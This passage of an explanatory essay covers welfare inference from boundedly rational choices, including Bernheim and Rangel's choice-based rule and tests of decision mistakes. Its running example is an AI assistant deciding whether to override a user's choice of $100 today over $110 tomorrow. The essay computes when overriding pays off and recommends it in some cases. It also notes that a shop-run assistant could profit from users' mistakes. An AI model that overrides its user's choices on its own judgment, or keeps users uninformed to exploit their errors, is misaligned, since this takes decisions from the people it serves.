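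Akgün and Gerasimou also analysed real choices from two experiments, one with four options and one with five. Most participants' choices fitted a single ranking. Among the rest, the theories of limited attention fitted more people's choices than the theory of elimination did, but they would also have fitted more random choices. There were often thousands of ways to fit one person's choices with four options, and hundreds of thousands with five. To narrow these down, Akgün and Gerasimou kept only the fits closest to rational choice, such as those in which the person considered the most options. This rule is reasonable, but it is an assumption about people that the data did not establish.

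Even when an effect is known, people's choices may not show how much harm it does. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes a model by Goldin and Reck in which people act as if leaving a default option had a cost. Part of this cost is real, such as the trouble of filling in forms, and the rest is a mistake. Suppose a worker stays in a pension plan although another would be worth $300 more, because they act as if switching cost $400. Staying leaves them $200 worse off if only $100 of that cost is real, but $100 better off if all of it is.

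A learner that considers both explanations will never change their relative odds by observing choices alone. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, pairs that choices can't distinguish always exist, so uncertainty can't remove the need for a normative assumption. Other evidence may still help. For example, the worker could say how long the forms would take, or the assistant could offer to fill them in. If the worker then agrees to switch, the forms were probably a real burden, and the assistant has removed it.

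### Acting while in doubt

A learner that remains uncertain still has to do something. Suppose the person in the 70/30 example gets a new offer from a different stranger, $100 now or $110 tomorrow, and an assistant could make them wait. If the person is a hyperbolic discounter, say that strangers are in fact reliable, so waiting gains them $10. If the person is a Bayesian, say that their doubts are correct, so the promise is worth only $55 and waiting costs them $45. Overriding the person is then worth

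0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $45 = −$6.50

The assistant should leave the choice alone, even though it thinks the person is probably biased. Overriding the choice has the higher expected value only if the probability that the person is Bayesian is below 10/55, or about 18%.

Most people like this one would be $10 better off if the assistant stepped in, but it can look for evidence first. If it has seen the person take the $100 at an earlier day-30 follow-up, the probability that the person is the Bayesian falls to 5% and overriding is worth $7.50. If it has seen the person wait, it does nothing. Before the follow-up, the expected gain from this policy is 0.66 × $7.50 = $4.95 per later offer, compared with nothing for an assistant that never checks and a loss of $6.50 for one that always overrides.

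Giving information is often better than overriding, because the assistant doesn't have to judge whether the person is biased. If it shows them how often strangers keep such promises, a Bayesian will change their mind only if they were too pessimistic. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in an economic model of people who can restrict someone else's options. If free information would let the other person choose without mistakes, anyone who would leave an error-free person alone can do better by providing it. The paper also notes that some may prefer to keep the other person uninformed because they benefit from the mistakes, and an assistant run by a shop might have the same incentive.

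Information helps a hyperbolic discounter less if they already know the facts. The assistant could offer a way to commit in advance to the $110, and a Bayesian who doesn't want that can decline.

### Relying only on choices that nobody has shown to be mistaken

An assistant can also avoid deciding between the explanations. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that doesn't require a theory of why people choose as they do. Under this rule, option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of when they choose or how the options are presented. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the two are left unranked.

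In the fruit example, the apple ranks above the banana and the banana above the cherries. The apple and the cherries remain unranked, because the person chose the cherries when offered only those two but chose the apple from the full bowl. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking has no cycles, so an assistant that only moves someone to higher-ranked options can't lead them back to where they started. They also prove that any other rule that never overrules a choice leaves unranked every pair that theirs does.

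Someone who plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100 on day 30 has made two conflicting choices, and the rule doesn't favour either. Some economists would trust the plan because the person made it calmly, while others would trust the later choice because the person felt what the money was worth only then. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the choices alone don't show which one to trust.

Bernheim and Rangel do allow an analyst to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Nobody should conclude that they wanted to walk in front of a car. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice for which there is such evidence and which contradicts the person's choices in other situations. By this standard, impatience alone is not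 a mistake. The assistant would need to find, for instance, that the person thought the $110 was due in a month when it was due the next day.

Excluding too few choices also causes errors. If the person in the fruit example never noticed the banana beside the apple, the rule wrongly ranks the apple above the banana. The rule's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how reliably an analyst can detect misunderstandings.

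Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested three ways to tell whether a pattern of choices is a mistake, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They checked whether people understood the options, asked how confident people were in their choices, and looked for the same pattern in a similar task where it was clearly an error. They applied these tests to people's caution about small bets and to their tendency to prefer a sure payment to a risky one, but not when the chances of both are reduced by the same proportion.

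The methods disagreed. Comparing tasks suggested that both patterns were errors, while low confidence suggested that the people who didn't show them were making errors. Checks of understanding didn't trace either pattern to a misunderstanding, but they missed many choices in the risk-free task that were plainly too low in value. People often reported low confidence because they didn't know how a bet would turn out or liked both options about equally. When people understood that one task involved no risk, most of the resemblance between the tasks disappeared.

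These results weaken two arguments described earlier. Enke and colleagues relied partly on low confidence to attribute hyperbolic discounting to error, and Oprea relied on a comparison with risk-free tasks. An assistant should therefore ask people what they think each option will bring, not how sure they feel. Bernheim and colleagues add that wrongly discarding a sound choice is worse than missing a bad one, because analysts can combine several tests to catch bad choices that one test misses.

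Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule may rank very few options when a person's choices conflict severely. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) makes the same criticism and offers a model in which people's attention depends on prices. If the model is right, observing choices at different prices shows which of two options is better for people even when they make errors. Designers can get more guidance by assuming more about how people choose, but the assistant then depends again on the accuracy of its behavioural model.

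### Where the 70% comes from

The starting probabilities matter too. An assistant that starts at 95/5 instead of 70/30 will override the person at once, because 5% is below the 18% threshold. If it first sees the person wait at a day-30 follow-up, the probability of hyperbolic discounting falls only to 68%. After a second wait it falls to 19%, close to where the 70/30 learner was after one. Designers who choose different starting probabilities will come to agree if the evidence can separate the explanations, but not otherwise.

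Designers can at least check whether their disagreement matters by running the learner with several priors and comparing what the assistant does. With any prior that gives the Bayesian a probability above 18%, the assistant leaves the person alone until it has evidence. Designers can also improve the prior by asking a sample of people whether they expect strangers to keep their promises.

But no survey can justify saying that a hyperbolic discounter gains $10 by waiting until tomorrow for $110 instead of taking $100 today. That figure values a dollar tomorrow the same as a dollar today, which the person taking the $100 doesn't do. Even if a learner were certain that someone discounts hyperbolically, its designers would still have to decide whether that person is better off with the $110.
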